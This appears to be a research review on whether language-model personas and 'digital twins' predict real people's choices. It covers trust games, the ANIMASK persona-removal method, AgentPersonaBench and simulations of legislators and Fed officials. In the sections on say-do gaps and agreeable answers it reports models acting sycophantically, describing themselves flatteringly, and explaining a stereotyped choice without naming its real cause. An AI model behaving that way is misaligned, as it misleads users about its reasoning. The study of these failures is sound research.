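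In the trust game, as in LaPiere's study, people's conduct was kinder than their words. The real participants averaged −0.16 on an index, running from −1 to 1, of whether they thought other people were trustworthy, fair and helpful, but they then sent strangers two thirds of their money. The simulations built from questionnaire answers erred in opposite directions on the two measures. They expressed a more favorable view of people than the real participants did, averaging 0.12, but sent only about half of their money.

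Personas that stressed privacy did lead to idealised answers in SP-ABCBench, a benchmark for simulated privacy attitudes and behaviour. A persona written around a single value gives the model little reason to predict that someone will sometimes accept cookies to get to a page. A two-hour interview about jobs, illness and debts contains many competing concerns, which may be why the interviews did not have the same effect in the games.

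### Twins built from 500 answers

The funhouse-mirrors study, which measured how close digital twins stay to the model's default, is the other large test of simulations of individual people. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that paper, describes the method. The twins come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. Over half of the questions come from personality tests, and the rest cover demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases in judgement, and prices.

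Twin-2K-500 had already reported that twins predicted answers they had not seen with 72 per cent accuracy, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. Those experiments were well known, so their results might have been in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 studies, including unpublished and newly designed ones, with members of the same panel. The topics ranged from politics and privacy to luxury goods and hiring, and the team preregistered 164 outcomes.

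The correlation between twins and people averaged about 0.20. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and statistically significant for 128, so the twins carried some information about individuals for almost every outcome, though usually not much. A conventional machine-learning program would have needed about 180 people's answers to the same question to match them. The twins did better on social questions and measures of personality, and worse on politics.

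How much the 500 answers appear to improve a twin can depend on the measure used. For one outcome, how far people felt a lack of control, twins built from demographics had a correlation of 0.105 with the real answers, and full twins had a correlation of 0.555. On Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure, which reflects the average distance between the predicted and real answers, the score rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, so the accuracy figures alone would suggest that the 500 answers had added almost nothing.

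The final version of the paper, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, sorts the twins' failures into five distortions. Park and colleagues checked their own simulations for all five.

| Distortion | What it means | Simulations from interviews and questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins stay close to the model's default and differ too little from one another | Agree with the person on 73% of attitudes and with the default on 64% |
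| Stereotyping | Twins resemble a prediction from demographics more than the person | Agree with the person slightly more often, by 3.6 points |
| Representation bias | Accuracy differs between social groups | Gap of 5.2 points by political ideology, the same as in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | Twins lean in one direction, for instance towards favourable views of people and technology | Almost no partisan lean; a slightly rosier view of other people |
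| Hyper-rationality | Twins are better informed and more rational than people | No better than demographics in the paid games |

Simulations built from the self-written paragraphs did badly on stereotyping. They agreed with the demographic prediction 75 per cent of the time and with the person who wrote the paragraph only 60 per cent of the time. Participants wrote the paragraphs to describe themselves to a stranger, but the model mostly used them to infer what type of person they were.

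It is hard to say why the interview simulations did better than the Twin-2K-500 twins. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and the survey questions they predicted were closer in subject to the interviews than, say, a study of luxury goods is to a personality test. Both studies fit the idea that a description of a person helps most in predicting answers to questions like the ones that produced it. Within the survey, questionnaire answers predicted most attitudes better than interviews did, but interviews were better for facts, work and religion.

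### Can twins replace some of the people in a study?

A weak correlation may still be useful if predictions are cheap enough. According to Park and colleagues, paying participants cost about 12 cents per answer in the second round, while an interview simulation cost about a third of a cent per answer. Researchers could question fewer people and use the twins' predictions for the rest.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examine whether this works, using a method called prediction-powered inference. A researcher questions a modest number of people, compares their answers with those of their twins to find the twins' average error, and then corrects a much larger set of twin predictions for that error. The corrected estimate is valid even if the twins are inaccurate, but its precision depends on whether their predictions distinguish people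 above the average from people below it.

The standard formula for the simplest case shows how much. Suppose the researcher wants to know an average and has as many twin predictions as she likes. If r is the correlation between twins and people, the best she can do is to reduce the number of people she needs from n to

n × (1 − r²)

At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, using twins would reduce the number of people a study needs from 1,000 to 960. At the interview simulation's correlation of 0.11 in the paid games, it would reduce the number to 988. The researcher must first interview everyone whose twin she uses, so she would do better to ask them the question during that interview.

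Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500, and added a study of what partisans believe about one another, chosen as an easier case because a person's party bears directly on the answer. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. Correcting the twins with a small human sample made their averages more accurate but often did not produce a stable gain in precision.

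Existing surveys may also provide averages more cheaply. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey. The survey's distribution of answers was closer to the participants' than any simulation's was. A company that only wants to know how many people hold an opinion should first look for an existing survey on it.

### How much of the measured behaviour is self-report?

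Both groups of researchers write about predicting behaviour, but most of what they predict is something people said. Park and colleagues scored their simulations of individuals on 205 items: 150 survey questions with fixed answers, six with numerical answers, 44 personality ratings and five games. Only the games involved a choice with money at stake.

Some of the survey questions concern conduct. One asks whether the person voted in 2016. A participant had told the interviewer, "I usually vote in every election", from which the model could infer a yes. But the researchers compared the prediction with the participant's own survey answer, not with voting records. If she liked to think of herself as a regular voter but had stayed at home that year, the interview, the prediction and the survey would all have agreed and been wrong. High accuracy on questions about habits shows that people describe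 themselves consistently, but they may consistently describe themselves too favourably.

The five psychology experiments add little evidence about operative values, because only one involved a real choice, and that choice was trivial. Participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medicines, then chose which small tasks to do, such as giving opinions on how to punish the employee or taking a quiz on the cost of healthcare. The other four experiments asked how upset they would feel about missing a bonus, how useful it had been to step into a quarrel between friends, whether they would harm a stranger for money, and whether, as an imaginary typist, they would offer a client a free sample. Park and colleagues found that simulations given interviews and questionnaire answers exaggerated the experiments' effects by a factor of about five. Even a perfect score would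 mostly have shown that a model can predict what people say they would do.

Peng and colleagues give similar examples of their 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article on social media and the likelihood of applying for a job. These are intentions, and large reviews have found that intentions correlate with behaviour at between 0.4 and 0.5. A twin that predicts an intention with a correlation of 0.20, and has no other information about the act, would predict the act with a correlation of about 0.1. The interview simulations achieved roughly the same correlation when Park and colleagues' participants had real money to divide.

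## When the model's own tendencies replace the person's

In the paid games, Park and colleagues' simulated players behaved much as the same model did when it had nobody to imitate. Averages can reveal a tendency that a model shows whoever it imitates, such as hyper-rationality in digital twins or a progressive lean in simulated parliaments, but not whether a particular choice came from the person or the model. To check, a researcher can delete the description of the person, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and ask for the choice again.

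### How a persona and a model combine in one choice

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, describe the probability of an action as the product of two factors:

p(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h)

Here a is the action, c is the persona and h is everything that has happened so far. q measures how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w measures how readily the model produces that action whatever the persona. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to organise their measurements and don't claim that a network literally multiplies two numbers.

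Suppose the engineer obtains the manager's promotion record and writes an accurate persona, which favours the agreeable candidate over the dissenter by 0.8 to 0.2. The model's own tendency from training favours the dissenter by 0.9 to 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the agreeable candidate and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the dissenter. Dividing each by their sum gives 31 and 69 per cent, so the model will usually promote the dissenter even though its instructions describe the manager correctly. If the persona is written from her interviews instead, both factors favour the dissenter, and we can't tell from the answer alone which was responsible.

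If w is zero for some action, no persona can produce that action. The model may still describe it fluently in an interview, because describing it is a different action with its own weight.

### Removing the persona at the moment of choice

Zhang and colleagues tested this on fictional characters. They took 20 English short stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the six models they studied could recognise or continue them. They cut each story off somewhat past the middle and had a model use the text so far to write a persona card for each main character, covering traits, values, relationships, private knowledge and typical reactions. One of the six models then played all the main characters while other models ran the surrounding world.

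Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers replayed the moment with the card replaced by the sentence "You are a character in this story". They kept the name, the location, the factual memories and the story so far. This produced 3,846 pairs of choices. A judge model sorted every action into one of five classes by how forceful it was: *yield*, *hold* (wait or avoid acting), *press* (pursue a goal by ordinary means), *oppose*, and *cross* (cross a line by force, threat, theft or deception). The judge also read each card and situation without seeing the action, and named the class that fit the persona, plus a neighbouring class if the card clearly supported it.

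*Adherence* is the share of choices that fall within the range the persona supports. *Efficacy* is the share that fall within that range and also differ in class from the choice the model makes without the persona. The card for one character, Sela, calls for direct investigation and confrontation. If the model confronts someone as Sela but would have waited without her card, the choice counts towards both measures. If it would have confronted them anyway, the choice counts only towards adherence.

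| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | How often the persona prevailed when the default fell outside its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 18% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 16% | 60% |

The persona visibly changed fewer than one choice in five, because on about three choices in four the model's default was already something the character might do. Adherence alone therefore overstates the persona's effect. The last column is more encouraging, since it shows that when the model's default conflicted with the character, every model except Gemini followed the persona more often than not. A persona therefore matters most when the person is unlike the model, and in those cases the models follow it a little over half the time.

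Efficacy probably understates the influence of the persona, because a model without the card can still infer a good deal about the character from the story so far, which was written with the card in place. When GPT-5.5 played whole stories without any cards, it still scored about 79 out of 100 in interviews about its characters, compared with 91 to 96 when it had them. Zhang and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, the share of choices that the persona changed lies between efficacy and adherence. For GPT-5.5, those bounds are 17 and 86 per cent.

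Some changes also don't show up in the five classes at all. Promoting the dissenter and promoting the agreeable candidate would both normally count as *press*, so a persona that reversed the manager's decision would have an efficacy of zero. Anyone who applies the method to a real person should compare the specific choices.

It is also not always obvious what a persona calls for. When the three authors labelled 300 of the choices by hand, their agreement on this was only 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model agreed with their majority label about as well, at 0.54. On a subset with many conflicts, efficacy was 18 per cent according to the human labels and 25 per cent according to the judge's.

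### Are the models too cautious?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. Their example is Isolde, whose character card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and got full marks. But when the card called for forceful action, she backed away, and so did the model when run without her card.

The totals support this only in part.

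| What the persona calls for | Share of choices | Followed with the persona | Followed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder in 20 per cent of cases. *Cross* is the top of the scale, so any miss had to be milder. When a persona called for yielding or holding, the character missed more often, in about a third of cases, and nearly always by doing something stronger. These misses look as much like a pull towards the middle of the scale as like caution. The default did also lean towards caution, as it was weaker than the persona's call on one choice in six and stronger on one in ten.

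Whole stories show the tendency more clearly. The human writers resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but only 7 of the 240 simulated versions ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but under all six models she has neither accepted nor refused it when the story ends. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because 102 of the simulations ran out of rounds while the story was still moving, and the models that ran the world may have slowed the story down. Even so, if a simulated manager keeps postponing an awkward promotion, the delay could come from the model's habit and reveal nothing about the real manager.

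### Passing an interview about oneself

At five points in the story, the researchers asked every character about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and barely declined. Yet the correlation between a character's trait score and the efficacy of its persona ranged from −0.22 to +0.09 across the six models, so a high trait score didn't indicate that the persona was influencing the character's choices.

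A low correlation was partly to be expected, because scores bunched near the top and a character whose values match the model's default will have low efficacy however well the model portrays the character. Adherence, which measures how often characters act within their persona, is a fairer comparison. Under GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, characters who failed the interviews had lower adherence than those who passed, but under the other four models their adherence was equal or higher. An engineer who questions a simulated manager about her values and gets excellent answers has therefore learned almost nothing about how the simulation will fill a post.

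A persona written in the prompt is easy to remove, though for a well-known person the engineer would have to remove the name too, since the model's training data may include text about her. A fine-tuned persona is harder to remove because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The nearest equivalent would be to give the same choice to the model from before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuned personas behave differently from prompted ones.

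The method also can't show that a persona made the model more accurate. If the manager's interviews push a neutral model towards promoting dissenters, but she doesn't promote them in practice, the persona counts as highly effective even though it misrepresents her. To detect the error, the engineer still needs to know whom she promoted.

### When the trait is written in the prompt

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks much better in *AgentPersonaBench*. They gave 20 models synthetic profiles with hundreds of attributes each and set them everyday tasks that depend on one or more of those attributes but don't mention them. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in keeping with the profile on 84.7 per cent of the 2,460 tasks, and the weakest did so on 50.5 per cent.

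One profile includes a vegan diet, and the researchers test whether the model keeps to it in four settings, which they call surfaces. In a *survey*, the model answers three questions about meals, each with two plant-based and two meat options, and passes only if it picks a plant-based option every time. Random answers would pass 12.5 per cent of the time. In a *chat*, a scripted assistant recommends dinners and keeps suggesting animal products, such as salmon for just one night. On the *web*, the model orders from a mock restaurant site, and in an *app*, it orders through a desktop program by looking at the screen and clicking. Software checks most results by the options chosen or the final order, so the model can't pass those tests just by sounding like a vegan.

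These tests reveal failures that an interview would miss. One profile describes a social media sceptic setting up a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models in the study, completed the set-up without difficulty but installed photo-sharing and public feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app.

Huang and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios matched across all four surfaces. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80 and 89 per cent of scenarios on each surface, but only 64.3 per cent on all four. GPT-5.6 Luna scored lowest, passing 37.9 per cent on all four. Of the scenarios that Luna passed in the survey, it failed 31 per cent in the app, although clicking errors may explain some of these failures. A model that expresses a trait in a questionnaire may therefore not act on it elsewhere.

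Astra's result of 64 per cent looks worse than it is because the model had to pass on all four surfaces. If its failures on those surfaces were unrelated, its separate pass rates would multiply to about 52 per cent, so 64 per cent shows some consistency across surfaces. Chance also affects the verdicts within a surface. When the researchers repeated the benchmark with two models, 8 to 26 per cent of the verdicts changed between runs.

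The 84.7 per cent is also less at odds with ANIMASK than it seems, because it measures adherence, and the models in ANIMASK scored 80 to 86 per cent on that. Huang and colleagues left a comparison without the persona to future work, so their results don't show how many tasks a model would have passed without one. It would probably have passed few of the vegan's tasks, but a model that is cautious by default could pass as a cautious investor without using the profile. Attitudes to risk were among the traits that models followed most reliably on every surface, which may mean that these traits are easy to apply or that the models' defaults already match them.

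A synthetic profile is also much easier to follow than a real person because the relevant preference is in the prompt. The model has to notice the word "vegan", or something equivalent, among hundreds of other facts and realise that it matters for dinner. An agent that orders food for somebody needs this skill. But the priority that governs the manager's promotions appears nowhere in her interviews. A profile based on them would list "welcomes dissent", and the benchmark would count promoting the dissenter as a pass, so a model with a perfect score would get her promotions wrong.

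The benchmark also defines what the simulated person is like, so the profile can't differ from the truth. A real vegan may eat a slice of a friend's birthday cake, but the benchmark would count that as a failure. Reviewers made sure that traits tested in the same task were independent of one another, whereas the manager's wish for argument conflicts with her wish for a united division. Even independent traits were hard for weaker models to combine. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72 per cent of tasks that tested one trait and 41 per cent of those that tested several, though some drop is inevitable when every check has to succeed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they test whether models follow declared traits, not whether they predict people. High adherence isn't sufficient for a good imitation, but it is necessary, because a model that ignores what it has read about someone can't use the clues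 in it.

### Do simulated players behave as the model expects?

A model also has general beliefs about how different kinds of people act. An engineer might hope to use them to infer how the manager acts from what she says. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models apply such beliefs when they play a role.

The researchers used the trust game, giving the first player 10 dollars. They asked three open models how a person's age, education or personality would affect the amount sent. The same models then role-played 50 synthetic people, one at a time. If a model predicted that older people would send more, its older characters should send more.

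The models' expected ranking of groups often did not match the actual ranking. The median correlation between the two ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Explaining the game before asking for the model's expectations didn't improve the match. When the researchers asked for amounts in dollars, the models exaggerated how much the groups would differ.

Mannekote and colleagues then put beliefs into the characters' instructions. Giving a model its own earlier beliefs raised the correlation between beliefs and play from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2 27B. When the beliefs were slightly altered, the correlation was at most 0.30. A sentence in the prompt such as "people like her say they want criticism but punish it" might therefore have little effect or the wrong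 effect.

These rankings are a crude measure. When there are two groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. A model playing a 60-year-old also has no access to the amounts it sends when playing 30-year-olds, which makes it hard to send more than those amounts. All three models are old and small by current standards.

In another test, the models predicted their own play as a character over six rounds against an opponent who always returned the same sum. For most combinations of model and opponent, the error grew as the models predicted further ahead. Asking a simulated manager what she will do next year is therefore a poor substitute for simulating the year. Whether either method matches the real manager is a separate question.

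### The model's own say-do gap

Models' descriptions of their own tendencies, like people's, don't always match what they do. So the engineer can't rely on asking a model which values it leans towards and correcting for them.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer 23 general questions of principle, then to make concrete choices that involved the same principles. The probability that a model followed its stated principle changed by an average of about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to most of the general questions but made choices in the concrete cases.

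In one example, GPT-4.1 was given a very short persona. Answering as Peter, who is attractive and earns 80,000 dollars, it chose a very attractive partner over one with a higher income. Answering as Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the higher income. It explained Kate's choice by her wish for compatibility and didn't mention her sex, the only thing that had changed. Someone who saw only Kate's answer might mistake the model's stereotype for her personal preference.

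Some of the deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Someone could consistently hold both views, because the general question involved only one death. The general question behind the dating example was about what people in general prefer, and neither Peter's nor Kate's taste needs to match that.

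The measured gap also depends on whether models may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings sometimes barely agreed; for Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions and the researchers dropped those answers. Much of the apparent gap had come from forcing models to rank values between which they had no clear preference. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, leaving so few real choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

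Mahajan and colleagues next tested a prompt much like a persona that lists someone's values in order. They put each model's own stated ranking into its prompt and repeated the dilemmas. A few models followed the ranking more closely than before, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. They cite earlier work in which such prompts helped a good deal with three values but only slightly with six. Real people have more than six values, and a stranger's ranking ought to be harder for a model to follow than its own.

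### Agreeable answers

Models also tend to describe themselves in flattering terms. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models scored unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, much as people do when they want to make a good impression. Han and colleagues also compared six small open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterward, the models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

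An imitation model can therefore inherit social desirability bias from two sources. The manager presents herself well to journalists, and the model's training favours socially desirable answers. Both biases shift the model's imitation of her in the same direction. As with the equal split of 10 dollars, they are easier to tell apart when the model imitates someone with unusual answers, such as a man who openly says he bears grudges.

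Han and colleagues also gave 12 models an agreeable persona and measured its effect with a personality questionnaire and a test of *sycophancy*. In the sycophancy test, the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it switches its answer. The questionnaire scores made it easy to tell which models had received the persona, but the rate of switching hardly helped. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control changed the questionnaire scores but not how many cards a model turned over in a gambling task.

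This seems to show that a persona changes how a model describes itself but not how it behaves. However, agreeableness is a very broad trait, and an agreeable person doesn't have to give up a moral opinion just because somebody disagrees. ANIMASK, which used newer models and far more detailed personas, found that removing the persona changed some of the models' choices.

### When a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

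Several of the same researchers reconsidered that result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in humans too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. So they replaced the personality questionnaire with questions about the task that followed, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game. Davidson and Jaccard had made the same change with their questions about the pill.

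The specific questions predicted behaviour, at least within one conversation. Across 11 models, their average correlation with behaviour was 0.67 for honesty about the model's own confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The Big Five traits predicted none of these. But on a test of implicit bias, the specific questions had a correlation of −0.59, so models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them. The average correlation also varied greatly between models, from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

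However, the questionnaire answers were still in the model's context when it began the task. The researchers had also asked the model to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated. When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations, the answers were no longer linked to sycophancy. They were still linked to honesty, and to implicit bias, which Kocielnik and colleagues attribute to training. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. A model's statements can predict its behaviour if the questions are specific and either training has fixed the behaviour or the statements are still in the model's context.

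Personas made a model's questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not bring its behaviour into line with those answers. If an engineer asks the simulated manager about dissent and then asks in the same chat whom she would promote, the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second. If the two answers agree, the model may only be staying consistent with what it already said. The engineer should ask about the promotion in a new conversation, and then again without the persona.

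## Public figures simulated from their speeches and profiles

Politicians, central bankers and judges leave a public record of their words and decisions. A researcher can model a senator from her speeches and check the model against her votes, whereas the engineer in the manager's firm can check very little without a confidential personnel file. Several groups have simulated public figures, but hardly any have given a model only a person's own statements and then tested it on that person's decisions.

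### What public speech is for

Public figures usually speak to achieve something, such as winning votes. An official at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wants investors to know roughly where interest rates are heading, because surprises move asset prices sharply. A judge who interrupts a lawyer may be testing the argument or making a point to the other judges. Participants in Park and colleagues' study had much less to gain from their two-hour interviews with an AI.

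Public speech probably hides some motives better than a private interview would. Few senators will tell a rally that they backed a bill to keep a committee seat, and their staff may have written the speech. But public speech is better evidence in other respects. Senators often say how they will vote on a particular bill, and Davidson and Jaccard found that specific questions predict behaviour far better than general ones. Politicians also face consequences for breaking public promises, so they have a reason to keep them. A method that worked for senators might therefore fail for the manager, since no reporter will ask her why she promoted the quieter candidate.

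Votes need interpretation too. When a legislator votes with her party against her own judgement, her vote shows that she cares a good deal about loyalty or her career, but it doesn't show what she thinks of the bill.

### Sounding like the person

In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from thirty episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, as the politician, journalist or other guest who had been on the panel. They asked 948 people in the UK to rate the real and impersonated answers. People who saw one answer at a time rated the impersonations 0.66 standard deviations more authentic than the real answers. When people saw both answers side by side, the difference fell to 0.22.

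The raters gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong person, so they knew something about the speakers. Yet they judged about half of the impersonations to differ in content from the real answer and only about a third to be similar. Similarity had almost no relation to perceived authenticity (a correlation of −0.16). An answer can evidently sound like someone without matching what she said, let alone what she would do, although some differences are harmless because a politician might answer the same question differently on another night. Raters can only compare an answer with the speaker's public image, which consists largely of her espoused values. The real speakers were also at a disadvantage to ChatGPT because they had to answer live on television.

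Legislative simulations can seem realistic for the same reason. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (Baker and Azher, 2024) simulated six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, using traits and policies that GPT-3.5 had written for them. A high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer rated the debates for believability, and their average scores ranged from 6.4 to 8.1 out of 10. Baker and Azher did not compare the debates with real outcomes, so these scores don't establish whether the simulated senators would act like the real ones. Their simulated Marco Rubio argued for substantial military aid to Ukraine, but in April 2024 the real Rubio voted against a package that contained it. That package also included aid for Israel and Taiwan, so his vote doesn't prove the simulation wrong about Ukraine.

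Models can also invent convincing justifications for political decisions. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to guess the official justifications for 15 Romanian bills. The best three scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real text. All six did well on routine bills, such as those putting EU directives into national law, but for politically unusual bills they gave plausible reasons with no basis in the official record.

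### Votes in the European Parliament

The largest test of individual votes covers 27,770 decisions by 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 important votes in 2024. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, told a model to act as each member and vote for a proposal, vote against it or abstain. To explain the proposal, they gave the model speeches by representatives of the political groups, with names and parties removed.

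The best model, Llama3-70B, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for". F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of a given kind that are right with the share of real cases of that kind that it finds. The weighted version averages the scores for the three kinds of vote according to how common they are. About 77 per cent of the real votes were "for", so always predicting "for" gives an F1 of 0.87 for that kind and zero for the others, or 0.77 × 0.87 = 0.67 overall. But those predictions are right about 77 per cent of the time, so this is a stronger baseline than its F1 score suggests.

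Kreutner and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama3-8B, different amounts of information about each member. Most of the improvement came from being given the member's party.

| What the model received | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| No model: "for" every time | 0.666 |
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name, party, group, country, age, gender and birthplace | 0.728 |
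| Summary of the member's Wikipedia article | 0.724 |

The longer Wikipedia summaries sometimes helped the small models but slightly lowered the scores of the two large ones. Neither kind of persona was built from the member's own speeches or interviews, so the study shows how well a model can predict votes from a party label but doesn't test whether a politician's words predict her votes.

The models predicted votes worst where a member's priorities were most likely to conflict. Llama3-70B almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues note that a member may abstain when her European group, which affects her influence in the Parliament, disagrees with her national party, which selects candidates for the next election. Abstentions were 6 per cent of votes, so missing nearly all of them barely affected the score. The model also did worse for groups on the far left and far right,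 whose votes differed most from its default, which was to approve 43 of the 47 proposals.

The simulated members of a national party disagreed with one another almost as much as the real ones (a median variance of 0.11, compared with 0.13). Matching the overall level of disagreement doesn't show that the model identified the right dissenters. The random prediction in the ten-dollar example also got the proportion of sharers right.

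### From tweets to votes in Congress

Mou, Wei and colleagues (2021) used American legislators' own words more directly. In *Align Voting Behavior with Public Statements for Legislator Representation Learning*, they trained a network on members' voting records and Twitter activity. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) later compared methods on votes in the House of Representatives and found that this one predicted 83 to 90 per cent correctly, depending on how much of the record it trained on. Because the method also learned from past votes, its accuracy doesn't show how much the tweets contributed. Li and colleagues' own simulated legislators reached about 92 per cent without tweets, using biographies, sponsored bills and a sample of past votes.

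*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing words alone. The researchers gave a small model, Llama-3-8B, access to each member's tweets. For each of 13 bills, the model answered 20 questions about the bill with tweets in the member's name, but was never asked how the member would vote. The researchers then mapped members by the similarity of their generated tweets and predicted each member's vote from the known votes of the members nearest on the map. Median accuracy over the 13 bills was 87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when they made the map from the real tweets that the model had consulted.

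Helm and colleagues infer that the model turned tweets with little information about votes into tweets with more. But by the data-processing inequality, generated tweets can't contain more information about a member than the prompt and the trained model already contained. The prompt also named the member, and a model that recognises the name can probably link it to her party. The extra accuracy may therefore come largely from party membership. On some bills, assuming that every member votes with her party predicted votes better than the generated tweets did.

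On other bills, where party predicted votes poorly, the generated tweets did better than that rule. Helm and colleagues used the generated tweets to estimate which senators would break with their party on four bills that the House had already voted on. A senator got a high "flip score" if her generated tweets resembled those of a House member from the same party who had crossed party lines. Senators with higher scores crossed more often. But a senator automatically scored zero if nobody from her party had crossed in the House, so part of this relationship could have come from the House votes alone. A stronger test would leave those senators out.

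For judges, the closest equivalent to tweets is the questions they ask in court, which at least concern the case they are about to decide. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) describes statistical models that learned each US Supreme Court justice's habits of questioning from earlier cases. They correctly predicted 73 per cent of individual votes between the 1998 and 2015 terms. For comparison, the side bringing the appeal wins about 60 per cent of cases. The models also learned from the justices' past votes. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) uses language models to generate questions a particular justice might ask, so that lawyers can practise. A simulated justice could be very useful for practice without indicating how the real one will vote.

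### Predicting a committee and predicting its members

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built personas of 17 officials from biographies and nearly 25,000 extracts from their speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts. Software matched a persona's answers to the right official 48 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. It could not reliably distinguish sentences completed by the personas from the officials' own.

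The personas also ranked officials from "hawks", who favour higher rates, to "doves", who favour lower ones. Roughly four in five pairs of officials were in the same order as in a ranking based on news coverage. A plain average of each official's statements, without any simulation, matched the news-based ranking equally well. Officials' reputations as hawks or doves depend heavily on how they talk, so matching those reputations mostly confirms that the personas learned the officials' stated views.

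Helm and Dassori then combined the personas' answers to predict what the committee would do. Three other groups instead simulated the committee's meetings: Kazinnik and Sinclair (*FOMC In Silico*, 2026), Hou, Rao and colleagues (*FedSight AI*, 2025), and Seok, Wen and colleagues (*MiniFed*, 2024).

| Study | Meetings | Committee's decision predicted correctly | Always guessing the most common decision | Checked against individual members' votes? |
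|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218, from 2000 to 2026 | 91% | 66% | No |
| Hou and colleagues | 16, in 2023 and 2024 | 94% | 56% | No |
| Seok and colleagues | 8, in 2018 | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| Helm and Dassori | 2022 to 2025 | 69% | 47% | No |

The high figures are weak evidence that the models understood any particular official. Hou and colleagues sorted past committee members into three types and simulated one member of each type, rather than individual officials. They also gave the models economic data and the odds implied by financial markets. Their measure of "agent accuracy" compares each simulated vote with the committee's decision. A model can evidently predict that decision by working out what most economists would do with the same information.

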